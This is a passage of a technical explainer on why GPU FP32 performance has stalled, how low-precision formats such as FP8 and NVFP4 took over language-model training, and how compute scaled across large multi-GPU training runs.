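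NVIDIA began joining two dies in one package with Blackwell in 2024. It had put two GPUs on one board before, as in the K80, but those communicated through a relatively slow switch. Blackwell's dies have a much faster direct link and operate as a single GPU. Rubin uses the same kind of connection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*.

Blackwell and Rubin each have two dies, but their FP32 performance has grown much less than their transistor count. NVIDIA gives 208 billion transistors for Blackwell and 336 billion for Rubin, 2.6 and 4.2 times as many as in the H100, while FP32 vector performance rose only 1.2-fold and 1.9-fold. Per die, it is 67 TFLOP/s for the H100, 40 for Blackwell and 65 for Rubin, so it has not improved since 2022, and Rubin's entire gain over the H100 comes from its second die. If Rubin had as much FP32 performance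 per transistor as the H100, it would reach about 280 TFLOP/s instead of 130. NVIDIA used the transistors for other things, above all low-precision matrix arithmetic.

### A forecast of the physical limit

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to estimate where FP32 vector performance will stop rising. They used Epoch AI's dataset of 1,948 GPUs, which ends in 2021, and combined two models. One relates a chip's performance to its features, and the other projects those features forward until they reach a physical limit.

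For the performance model they started with 21 candidate features, such as memory size and clock rate, and kept two: the number of cores and the process size. Process size is the figure in nanometres by which manufacturers name a generation of transistors. The fitted equation is

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size).

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu modeled GPU performance using core count and process size. Their model explains 95 percent of the variation in log performance, and core count alone explains 94 percent. Peak performance depends by definition on core count and clock rate, so process size is probably a proxy for clock rate, since smaller transistors can switch faster. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left clock rate out because it had improved little and many entries in their data lacked it.

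In the feature model, the number of cores doubles every 2.7 years and process size halves every 4.8 years. At these rates, the model predicts that a typical GPU's performance grows 34 percent a year, with about four-fifths of the growth coming from added cores. The performance of the most powerful GPUs grew a little more slowly, doubling every 2.69 years.

Two limits then stop the growth:

- **Transistor size.** Hobbhahn and Besiroglu take about 0.7 nanometres as the hard boundary, slightly more than the width of a silicon atom. Since heat or quantum effects could end the shrinking earlier, they draw the limit from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nanometres.
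- **Transistors per core.** After shrinking ends, designers can still add cores by making each one simpler. The lowest ratio in the data is 600,000 transistors per core, and about 2.4 million among GPUs used for machine learning. The model's limit has a median of about 1.35 million.

The projection consists of a thousand runs with different draws for the limits and different growth rates for the number of cores. In the median run, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and the number of cores stops growing around 2033. In most runs, performance reaches its ceiling between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s (100 to 1,000 TFLOP/s).

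### How the forecast has held up

The H100 was released after the data end, so it is a fair test of the performance equation. Using TechPowerUp's process size of 5 nanometres, the equation predicts 47 TFLOP/s, but the actual figure is 67. It also underestimates the P100, at 7.2 TFLOP/s instead of 10.6. The predicted ratio between the two chips is 6.6, close to the real 6.3, so the equation predicts growth better than a flagship's absolute performance.

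AMD's MI300X, at 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and later Rubin, at 1.3 × 10^14, have already passed the bottom of the predicted range for the final ceiling. If these packages count as single GPUs, the most pessimistic ceilings in the forecast were too low. The upper end of the range is still far off. At the pace the forecast gives for the fastest GPUs, a chip with Rubin's performance in 2026 would be followed by one at 10^15 FLOP/s in about 2034. The predicted dates are still untested, because the earliest is 2027.

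It is doubtful whether Rubin should count as one GPU here, because the forecast assumes that GPUs stay roughly the size of those on sale when Hobbhahn and Besiroglu wrote it, and Rubin has a second full-sized die. One of its dies reaches 6.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, still below the range. MI300X also combines several dies. So these chips show that a manufacturer can get around the limits on transistors by using more silicon, not that the limits are wrong.

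Hobbhahn and Besiroglu anticipated this objection and gave three replies. First, their model already accounts for growing dies, because larger dies appear in the data as more cores. That covers past growth, but they still calculated the ceiling for GPUs of roughly constant size. Second, a larger GPU costs more, so it does not improve performance per dollar, which matters more to buyers of compute. This is a good point, and it applies to dual-die packages as long as a second die costs about as much as the first. Third, a tenfold increase in die size would raise performance only by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. This relies on Pollack's rule, which describes making a single processor core more complex, but a larger GPU has more cores of the same kind. Their own equation gives an 8.3-fold gain for ten times as many cores, so size matters more to the ceiling than they allowed.

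A bigger problem is the number of transistors per core. The model reaches its ceiling only if this number falls towards 1.35 million, but NVIDIA has increased it. Rubin has 224 streaming multiprocessors. If each contains 128 FP32 cores, as in the H100, the chip has 28,672 cores and 11.7 million transistors per core. The forecast estimates what a manufacturer could build if it maximized FP32 performance. Companies that sell chips for AI have other priorities, so actual FP32 performance may level off well below the physical limit.

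Process size is also a weak measure of how close that limit is, because no part of a transistor has to match the size a manufacturer gives the process. NVIDIA plans to make Feynman, its GPU for 2028, on TSMC's A16 process, which Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* (2026) describes as a 1.6-nanometre technology. Taken literally, that figure would put transistors almost at the model's median limit two years early. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu knew that process size was not a real measurement, but used it because it had followed the real dimensions closely in the past. If process sizes now shrink faster than transistors do, the model's date for the limit will be too early.

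### What could still raise FP32 performance

#### More dies in a package

In March 2026, NVIDIA planned to double the number of compute dies again, to four, in the Rubin Ultra due in 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs*, 2026). Four dies like those in Rubin would provide about 260 TFLOP/s of FP32 vector performance. By the end of June, NVIDIA had reportedly dropped this design for one about half the size because of concerns about manufacturing (Shilov, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, 2026).

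The four-die Rubin Ultra seems to have been cancelled because of a mechanical problem. The base of the package reportedly warped, so the dies did not make full contact with it, according to Long Yue (2026), in *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议*. NVIDIA did not comment, and some observers said the cancellation had been known for months. TSMC is developing a method that assembles packages on large rectangular panels, but it aims for mass production only between late 2028 and mid-2029.

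#### Stacked dies

Feynman is due to have GPU dies stacked on top of one another, which fits more silicon into the same footprint and shortens the distance signals travel. The forecast leaves out such designs. Stacking makes cooling harder because heat from the lower dies has to escape through the upper ones. heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026) reports that chipmakers have not yet solved this for mass production and that Feynman could use more than 2,000 watts. So far, manufacturers have mostly stacked memory on processors, and memory gives off little heat. A stack of GPU dies would raise FP32 performance if both layers contained FP32 cores and the chip did not have to lower its clock much to stay cool.

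#### Better transistors

New transistor designs can still make chips denser and reduce the energy per operation. Estimates of the remaining room for improvement differ widely. Among the forecasts Epoch AI cites, a 2022 industry roadmap projects that the shrinking of basic chip dimensions will level off around 2028, while according to another analysis, transistor density could increase 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking works. Intel expected chips to reach 10^15 FLOP/s around 2030. Any of these gains would improve FP32 performance only if designers used them for FP32 cores or a faster clock, which they mostly did not do between the H100 and Blackwell.

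#### Bigger racks

NVIDIA now describes a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs as one accelerator. Together they have an FP32 vector peak of 9.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, nine times the highest ceiling in the forecast, but combining them doesn't make any individual GPU faster. Each GPU can read its own memory at 22 terabytes per second but can exchange data with the others at only 3.6 terabytes per second.

NVIDIA's March roadmap includes optical links that would connect 576 or even 1,152 GPU packages in 2028. But the company's next rack design, Kyber, has reportedly been delayed to 2028. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis blames problems with a circuit board inside the rack (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*).

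#### FP32 results from low-precision hardware

Software can also speed up a chip's 32-bit matrix arithmetic, without additional FP32 cores, by emulating it on the tensor cores. NVIDIA lists emulated FP32 matrix performance of 227 TFLOP/s for Blackwell and 400 for Rubin, compared with 67 without emulation for the H100's generation. From the H100's generation to Rubin, matrix performance rose sixfold while vector performance did not quite double, but the gain from emulation applies only to matrix multiplication.

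## Why did language-model training move below single precision?

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU can perform 130 trillion FP32 operations per second on its general-purpose cores. NVIDIA gives a peak of 35,000 trillion operations per second, 269 times as many, for training with 4-bit numbers on the GPU's tensor cores. The gap comes partly from the shorter numbers and partly from the tensor cores' design. Developers can use the extra speed because a neural network learns almost as well with coarsely rounded numbers, as long as a few sensitive calculations stay in 32 bits.

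### What fewer bits save and what they cost

Like long multiplication on paper, a multiplier circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. FP32 has 24 significant bits, counting the unstored leading 1, and the 16-bit format FP16 has 11. An FP32 multiplier should need about (24/11)² ≈ 4.8 times the area of an FP16 one. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), gives areas of 7,700 square micrometres for FP32 and 1,640 for FP16 on an older manufacturing process, a ratio of 4.7. The energy per multiplication falls from 3.7 picojoules in FP32 to 1.1 in FP16.

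Shorter numbers also use less memory and take less time to move. In Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from external memory uses 640 picojoules of energy, more than 170 times as much as multiplying it. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters fill 700 gigabytes in FP32 and 350 in a 16-bit format, so a chip can read the 16-bit version in half the time.

Formats shorter than single precision have a smaller range, lower accuracy or both. Engineers name the shortest formats by their number of exponent (E) and fraction (M, for mantissa) bits, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits.

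| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.00000012 |
| TF32 | 1, 8, 10 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.008 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision and BF16 more for range. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

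Neural networks can tolerate lower precision because each result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products, and rounding errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Errors in the same direction add up, and much of the work on low-precision training has gone into preventing them.

### How a tensor core multiplies matrices

The first tensor cores appeared in the V100 in 2017. As Del Sozzo and colleagues describe, each one multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices, A and B, and adds a third, C. It does this in four steps:

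1. It reads the 16 numbers in A and the 16 in B, all in FP16, and the 16 running totals in C, which can be in FP32.
2. For each of the 16 positions in the result, it multiplies the four numbers in a row of A by the four in a column of B. That makes 64 multiplications.
3. It adds the four products for each position to the running total there.
4. It outputs the new totals, which serve as C for the next pair of matrices.

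To multiply larger matrices, the software cuts them into tiles. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices gives a result of 1,024 × 1,024 tiles, and each tile takes 1,024 rounds of these steps. At 128 FLOP per round, the total is 137 billion FLOP, which matches the general formula 2MNK.

A tensor core can complete 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle, while a general-purpose core completes one. The V100 has 640 tensor cores, so its peak is

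640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 × 10^9 ≈ 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s,

or 125 TFLOP/s, eight times its FP32 speed of 15.7. According to Epoch AI, the V100's general-purpose cores reach about 31 TFLOP/s in FP16. Halving the number of bits therefore doubled the speed, and the tensor cores quadrupled it again.

Much of the tensor cores' advantage comes from needing fewer instructions. Before a general-purpose core can calculate anything, the chip has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules, 20 times the energy of an FP16 multiply-add. A tensor-core instruction triggers so much arithmetic that the overhead is only 22 percent of the arithmetic's energy.

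### Training with 16-bit numbers

Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, developed the method on which later low-precision training builds. The team came from Baidu and NVIDIA, and other researchers usually cite the paper under the name of another of its members, Paulius Micikevicius. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The software keeps a master copy of the parameters in FP32 and makes an FP16 copy of it.
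2. The forward pass uses the FP16 copy. Tensor cores multiply in FP16 and add up the products in FP32.
3. The software multiplies the loss, the number that measures the model's error, by a constant called the loss scale.
4. The backward pass computes the gradients in FP16. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change that a parameter needs.
5. The software converts the gradients to FP32, divides them by the loss scale and updates the master copy.

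Loss scaling keeps small gradients from rounding to zero in FP16. The smallest positive FP16 number is 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8, and anything less than half of that rounds to zero, so a gradient of 2 × 10^−8 would be lost. Multiplying the loss by 1,024 multiplies the gradient by the same factor, giving 2.048 × 10^−5, which FP16 stores as about 2.050 × 10^−5. Dividing by 1,024 in FP32 then gives 2.002 × 10^−8, an error of about 0.1 percent.

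A loss scale that is too large pushes gradients past 65,504, and they become infinite. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how software adjusts the scale automatically. The software starts with a value such as 2^15. Whenever a gradient overflows, it skips the update and lowers the scale, and after enough steps without an overflow, it raises the scale again.

The master copy keeps small updates from being lost to rounding. Just above 1, FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a parameter of 1 gives 1 again. After a thousand such updates, the parameter should be 1.1 but is still 1. FP32 is precise enough to record each update. When Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech-recognition model without an FP32 master copy, its accuracy was 80 percent worse in relative terms.

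Six image classifiers trained without loss scaling finished within 0.3 percentage points of their FP32 accuracy. Other networks needed it. An object detector failed to train without loss scaling, but with a loss scale of 8 it reached 77.1 percent average precision, compared with 76.9 percent in FP32. A language model diverged only after 300,000 steps, and a loss scale of 128 fixed the problem. Short tests of a format can therefore miss failures that appear late in training.

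The master copy raises the memory for parameters by half compared with FP32 training, from four bytes per parameter to six. Total memory still roughly halves, because most of it holds intermediate results for the backward pass, which are now stored in 16 bits.

BF16 makes loss scaling unnecessary. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, BF16 has the same exponent range as FP32, so a gradient of 2 × 10^−8 is far above its lower limit. But its numbers are further apart than FP16's, so small updates are even more easily lost to rounding, and the master copy of the weights is still important. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, short fine-tuning runs with large updates often work without a master copy, but long runs and reinforcement learning (training by reward) need one.

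### FP8 in DeepSeek-V3

NVIDIA's software had supported FP8 training for some time before the Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. But according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no earlier open-source large model had used it.

DeepSeek used FP8 for most matrix multiplications. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists the parts that stayed in higher precision: the input and output tables, normalisation, attention and the component that assigns tokens to experts. Because FP8 has a narrow range, the software first divides the numbers by a scale factor. If a whole matrix shared one factor, a single very large value would push most of the others towards zero, so DeepSeek used a separate factor for each group of 128 values or each block of 128 × 128.

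DeepSeek also had to work around a limitation of NVIDIA's FP8 tensor cores. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) reports that they added up products with only about 14 bits of precision. As the total grows, small products added to it are lost, just as small updates to an FP16 parameter are. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the partial sums to the general-purpose cores after every 128 products and added them up there in FP32.

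The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compared FP8 with BF16 training on two smaller models, one with 16 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 230 billion parameters trained on about 0.9 trillion. For both models, the FP8 loss differed from the BF16 loss by less than 0.25 percent. The final model has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the larger test model had about a third of its parameters and used about 6 percent as much data.

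*To FP8 and Back Again* treats DeepSeek's custom software as evidence that earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to be economical. It argues that new methods need rigorous tests because they might work only with familiar architectures and settings. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a competitive large model can be trained using FP8, but training it this way took specialist engineering. By September 2025, NVIDIA was describing FP8 training as widely adopted.

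### Training with 4-bit numbers

FP4 on its own is too coarse for training. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, adds a scale factor for every 16 values. Suppose the largest value in a group is 3. The software divides the group by 0.5, so that 3 becomes 6, the largest number FP4 can hold. A value of 0.7 becomes 1.4, rounds to 1.5 and reads back as 0.75. Similarly, 2.4 becomes 4.8, rounds to 4 and reads back as 2, while 0.1 becomes 0.2 and rounds to 0. Each group's scale factor takes 8 bits, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per value. NVFP4 also stores one FP32 scale factor for the whole matrix.

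NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) combines the format with four measures:

- **Some layers in higher precision.** About 15 percent of the network, mostly at the end, stays in BF16.
- **Stochastic rounding.** When the software rounds a gradient of 2.2, it chooses 2 with a probability of 80 percent and 3 with a probability of 20 percent. The average is correct, whereas ordinary rounding would give 2 every time.
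- **Random Hadamard transforms.** These add and subtract the values in a group with random signs, which spreads an unusually large value across the group. The effect cancels out in the multiplication.
- **Square blocks for parameters.** One scale factor covers 16 × 16 parameters, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded values.

Removing any one of them made the loss worse in a model with 12 billion parameters.

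NVIDIA tested NVFP4 on other models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) and then used it for its largest language model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues compared several versions of the method and combined the best parts. The table gives the loss gap to a higher-precision baseline and, for mixture-of-experts models, the number of active parameters.

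| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Baseline | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | Below 1%, then slightly above 1.5% at the end |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | 8 billion active | 1 trillion | BF16 | Below 0.6% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Below 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | BF16 | Below 0.81% |
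| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | BF16, in short segments | Below 0.4% on average |

#### How much does the loss gap matter?

The gap is barely visible on most tests of ability. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while its FP8 counterpart scored 62.62 percent. On coding, it averaged 56.7 compared with the FP8 model's 59.5, a difference NVIDIA suspects is noise.

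But closing a 1 percent gap in loss can take many more tokens. NVIDIA also trained an 8-billion-parameter model in MXFP4, an industry-standard 4-bit format with coarser scale factors. Its loss ended about 2.5 percent above BF16, compared with 1.5 percent for NVFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36 percent more tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss. At the same rate, the NVFP4 model would need 50 to 60 percent more tokens to match BF16. Training in 4-bit would still save time if it were several times faster than BF16, but not if it were only slightly faster.

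*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that NVFP4 sped up a whole training run by only about 20 percent over BF16, even though Blackwell's peak speed in NVFP4 is four to six times its BF16 peak. NVFP4 speeds up only the matrix multiplications done in that format, and converting numbers to it takes time. If those multiplications take half the time of a BF16 run and become four times faster, the whole run is only 1.6 times faster.

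Developers can close much of the gap by training the last part of a run in higher precision. In NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, switching to BF16 for the last 18 percent of the run matched the FP8 loss. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA tried a late switch to an 8-bit format on a larger model. The loss improved but the model did no better on tasks, so the company kept NVFP4 to the end.

The small gap for Nemotron 3 Ultra is encouraging because it comes from the largest model, but its baseline is weaker. NVIDIA branched off from the 4-bit run at three points and continued each branch in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second model entirely in BF16. In the last branch, which began after 16 trillion tokens, the gap shrank to 0.03 percent, but by then training was becoming unstable in both formats.

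#### Is 4-bit training stable?

Agrusa and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model failed after 300 billion tokens if every layer used NVFP4, even with their best method. Weaker methods often looked better at first, and the ranking of methods became stable only well after 150 billion tokens.

NVIDIA had two problems while training Nemotron 3 Ultra. After about 8 trillion tokens, the loss began to rise because NVIDIA had switched one sum of gradients in the output layer from FP32 to BF16 to save time. Some contributions to that sum had a weight of only 0.05, and BF16 lost them. NVIDIA fixed this by returning to an earlier checkpoint and computing the sum in FP32 again. The second problem came at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching from 4-bit arithmetic to BF16 did not help, so the 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the cause, but NVIDIA never found out what was. It stabilised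 the run by lowering the learning rate (the size of the updates) earlier than planned, and ended training at 20 trillion tokens.

4-bit training has worked at large scale for NVIDIA, but most of the evidence comes from NVIDIA itself, which sells the chips, and from models that combine transformer layers with another design called Mamba.

### How much speed did the shift bring?

In 2023, Epoch AI found that, compared with FP32 on the same chip, TF32 was on average about 5 times as fast, FP16 on tensor cores 8 times and 8-bit integers (INT8) 13 times. FP32 speed was doubling every 2.3 years, so these gains equal about five to nine years of FP32 progress. On the H100, the speedups were larger, at about 7, 15 and 30 times.

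A chip's speed in a number format depends on its design as well as on the number of bits. Wccftech lists Rubin at 250 trillion operations per second for 8-bit integers, while its peak for 8-bit floating point (FP8) is 17,500 trillion, because NVIDIA designed the chip for FP8.

The training compute of GPT-3, about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, shows what the formats mean for a single chip at peak speed:

| Chip and format | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Time to train GPT-3 |
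|---|---|---|
| V100, FP32 | 15.7 | 636 years |
| V100, FP16 on tensor cores | 125 | 80 years |
| H100, BF16 | 990 | 10 years |
| Rubin, FP32 | 130 | 77 years |
| Rubin, BF16 | 4,000 | 2.5 years |
| Rubin, FP8 | 17,500 | 208 days |
| Rubin, FP4 | 35,000 | 104 days |

Rubin in FP32 is only slightly faster than a V100 using its tensor cores, so switching formats in 2017 gave about the same speedup as the next nine years of FP32 progress. From the V100 in FP32 to Rubin in FP4, computing time falls by a factor of about 2,200. Faster general-purpose cores account for a factor of 8, and tensor cores and shorter formats account for a further factor of 269.

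These times are lower limits, because no real run reaches peak speed. Training usually runs at 20 to 70 percent of peak, according to Epoch AI, which would stretch the 104 days to between 5 and 17 months. Keeping 15 percent of the arithmetic in BF16, which is almost nine times slower than FP4 on Rubin, would increase the training time at peak speed from 104 days to 225. Using FP8 for that 15 percent instead would increase it to 120.

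A single Rubin GPU also has too little memory to hold the values used in training GPT-3. For each parameter, training usually keeps a master copy and two running averages of past gradients, all in FP32. For GPT-3, these take up 2.1 terabytes, while the GPU has 0.288 terabytes of memory.

### Huang's law

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that GPUs improve faster than Moore's law predicts. *IEEE Spectrum* first called this "Huang's law", according to NVIDIA's own article *Heeding Huang's Law*, by Merritt. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes a 2020 definition from *The Wall Street Journal*, that the performance of AI chips more than doubles every two years.

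Dally's 2023 talk makes a stronger claim, that the performance of a single chip in running AI models rose 1,000-fold in ten years. That is a doubling every year. He divides the gain into four factors:

16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000.

Shorter number formats contributed a factor of 16, and instructions that do more work at once, such as those for tensor cores, contributed a factor of 12.5. Better manufacturing contributed a factor of 2.5 and sparsity a factor of 2.

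Dally's chart starts with the K20X in 2012, at 3.9 trillion FP32 operations per second, and ends with the H100, at 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. Between the same two chips, FP32 vector performance rose only 17-fold. A factor of 2.5 probably understates the role of manufacturing, because smaller transistors made room for the tensor cores and so account for part of the gains that Dally assigns to formats and instructions.

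Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law mixes levels of precision, from FP16 down to FP4, even though shorter formats can do less. They say this makes its growth estimate nearly twice as high as their own. They also consider it implausible that formats can keep getting shorter. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit.

The objection about mixing formats matters less to a developer who gets an equally good model from 4-bit training, because the training does take less time. Without the factor for sparsity, which ordinary language models do not use, Dally's figure is a fair measure of how peak speed for AI has grown. It is a poor basis for forecasts, because its largest factor can grow little further.

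Dally expected the trend to continue and suggested ideas such as logarithmic numbers and separate scale factors for groups of 16 to 64 values. NVFP4 now uses such group scale factors. According to a summary of a lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally put the gain at 5,000-fold over 12 years, still about a doubling every year, with number formats again a main contributor.

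Marius Hobbhahn, who worked on Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs and its forecast of physical limits, later wrote that FP32 was not the right measure for modern machine learning. The FP32 results had led Hobbhahn to believe compute was growing more slowly than people thought. Hobbhahn now thinks effective growth is probably faster than Moore's law, counting tensor cores and lower-precision formats, but that most progress still comes from higher spending.

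### What is FP32 still used for?

Even 4-bit training depends on FP32. In *Dory1.0-4B*, the master copy of the parameters, the running averages of past gradients and the sums of new gradients stay in FP32. Tensor cores add up the products of 4-bit numbers in FP32, and NVFP4 uses an FP32 scale factor for each matrix.

Updating the weights in FP32 takes few operations on the general-purpose cores. *Dory1.0-4B* processes 6.3 million tokens between updates. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this requires about 38 million FLOP of matrix arithmetic for each parameter, while the update takes perhaps a dozen FP32 operations. A chip can therefore have modest FP32 vector performance and still train language models quickly. Narang and colleagues also found that doing long sums in FP32, in steps such as normalisation, did not slow training, because memory speed already limits those steps.

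Some scientific programs need full FP32 accuracy in large matrix multiplications. Rubin can emulate FP32 multiplication on its tensor cores by splitting each FP32 number into three BF16 numbers: a rough value, a correction and a correction to the correction. Each BF16 number has 8 significant bits, so three together match FP32's 24. Multiplying two numbers split this way takes 3 × 3 = 9 BF16 multiplications. At Rubin's BF16 peak of 4,000 TFLOP/s, this would allow at most 444 TFLOP/s, which is consistent with the 400 that Wccftech lists for FP32 matrix multiplication.

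## How did faster chips turn into larger training runs?

Training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, took about a billion times as much computation as training AlexNet, the image classifier that drew researchers to GPUs in 2012. Each GPU used for Grok 4 had only about 42 times the FP32 vector performance of one used for AlexNet. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the growth in training computation came from using more chips, and the rest came from faster chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer runs.

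### Five training runs

| Model | Year | Chips | Length of run | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2 GTX 580s | 5 to 6 days | 4.5 × 10^17 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100s, up to about 10,000 | About 2 weeks | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Reportedly about 25,000 A100s | Reportedly about 3 months | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 16,384 H100s | More than 2 months | 3.8 × 10^25 |
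| Grok 4 | 2025 | Up to 200,000 H100s and H200s | Unpublished | About 5 × 10^26 |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet at the University of Toronto to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They used two gaming cards, each with 3 gigabytes of memory and an FP32 peak of 1.58 TFLOP/s. The network was too big for one card, so they put half of it on each. It needs about 0.7 billion multiply-adds per image, and they went through 1.2 million images about 90 times:

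0.7 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP.

The factor of 2 is there because a multiply-add counts as two operations, and the factor of 3 is there to include the backward pass. At peak speed, the two cards could have done about three times as many operations in five and a half days, so they ran at roughly 30 percent of peak.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in a Microsoft cluster with about 10,000 V100s. At the pace they trained AlexNet, two GTX 580s would have needed more than 10,000 years to do the same work. Epoch AI estimates that the actual run took two weeks and that Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, could repeat it in under two hours. If all 10,000 V100s took part, each averaged about 26 TFLOP/s, or 21 percent of its 16-bit peak.

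Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares this with the 800 GPUs that Google used in 2016 for NASv3, a program that searched for better network designs. Meta reported about 400 TFLOP/s per chip, or 41 percent of the 16-bit peak. At that speed, the run would take 67 days without interruptions. In one 54-day stretch, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and most came from faulty hardware.

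How much faster chips contributed to larger training runs depends on which models are compared. From AlexNet to GPT-3, training compute grew 700,000-fold, and a 5,000-fold increase in the number of chips accounted for most of that growth. From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B, training compute grew 120-fold, but the number of chips rose only 1.6-fold. The run was almost five times as long, and each chip did 15 times as much useful work per second. That 15-fold gain combines a 7.9-fold higher 16-bit peak with a near doubling of utilisation. FP32 vector performance rose less, by 4.3-fold between the V100 and the H100.

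Grok 4 had the largest known training run on Epoch AI's 2026 list of key findings. Developers have probably completed larger runs since. In 90 days, 200,000 H100s at 40 percent of their FP8 peak would perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4. But most leading companies no longer publish enough information to estimate their training compute reliably.

Some compute figures in the table are also uncertain. The GPT-4 figure relies on second-hand reports about the hardware. For some other closed models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, a level GPT-4 was the first to reach.

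### How thousands of chips share one run

The largest models do not fit on one GPU. For Llama 3.1 405B, the master copy of the parameters and the averages of past gradients alone take up 4.9 terabytes, enough to fill 61 H100s. Developers split the work in three main ways and combine all three for the largest models.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch, the text the model reads between two updates. The copies then average their gradients so that they all make the same update. For a model the size of GPT-3, each copy has to send about 700 gigabytes per update if the gradients are in 16 bits. But this exchange happens only once per update, and much of it can overlap with the backward pass, so fairly slow links are enough. The batch size limits the number of copies, because adding copies means either giving each one less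 text or enlarging the batch, and beyond a certain size a larger batch barely improves the update.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. Eight chips might each hold an eighth of a matrix's columns, multiply the same inputs by those columns and produce an eighth of the outputs. The chips then have to combine their results before the calculation can continue. In a standard transformer layer, this happens twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, and the chips often have to wait for the exchange to finish.

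This is where fast links matter most. Take a layer of GPT-3's width, 12,288, and let eight H100s process 8,192 tokens at 400 TFLOP/s each. The matrix multiplications of the forward pass take

2 × 12 × 12,288² × 8,192 ÷ (8 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 9.3 milliseconds.

The layer's output contains 8,192 × 12,288 numbers of two bytes each, or 201 megabytes. The GPUs usually add up their results in a ring, which requires each GPU to send 1.75 times this amount in each of two exchanges. NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between the GPUs in a server, carries 450 gigabytes per second in each direction on the H100, so the exchanges take 1.6 milliseconds. Over a network that gives each GPU 50 gigabytes per second, they would take 14 milliseconds, longer than the arithmetic. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server.

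Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different groups of chips, like the stations of an assembly line. Only the outputs at the boundaries have to travel, so the links can be slower. But the last group has nothing to do until the first piece of work reaches it, and the first group runs out of work early. With p groups and a batch cut into m pieces, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for a fraction

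(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

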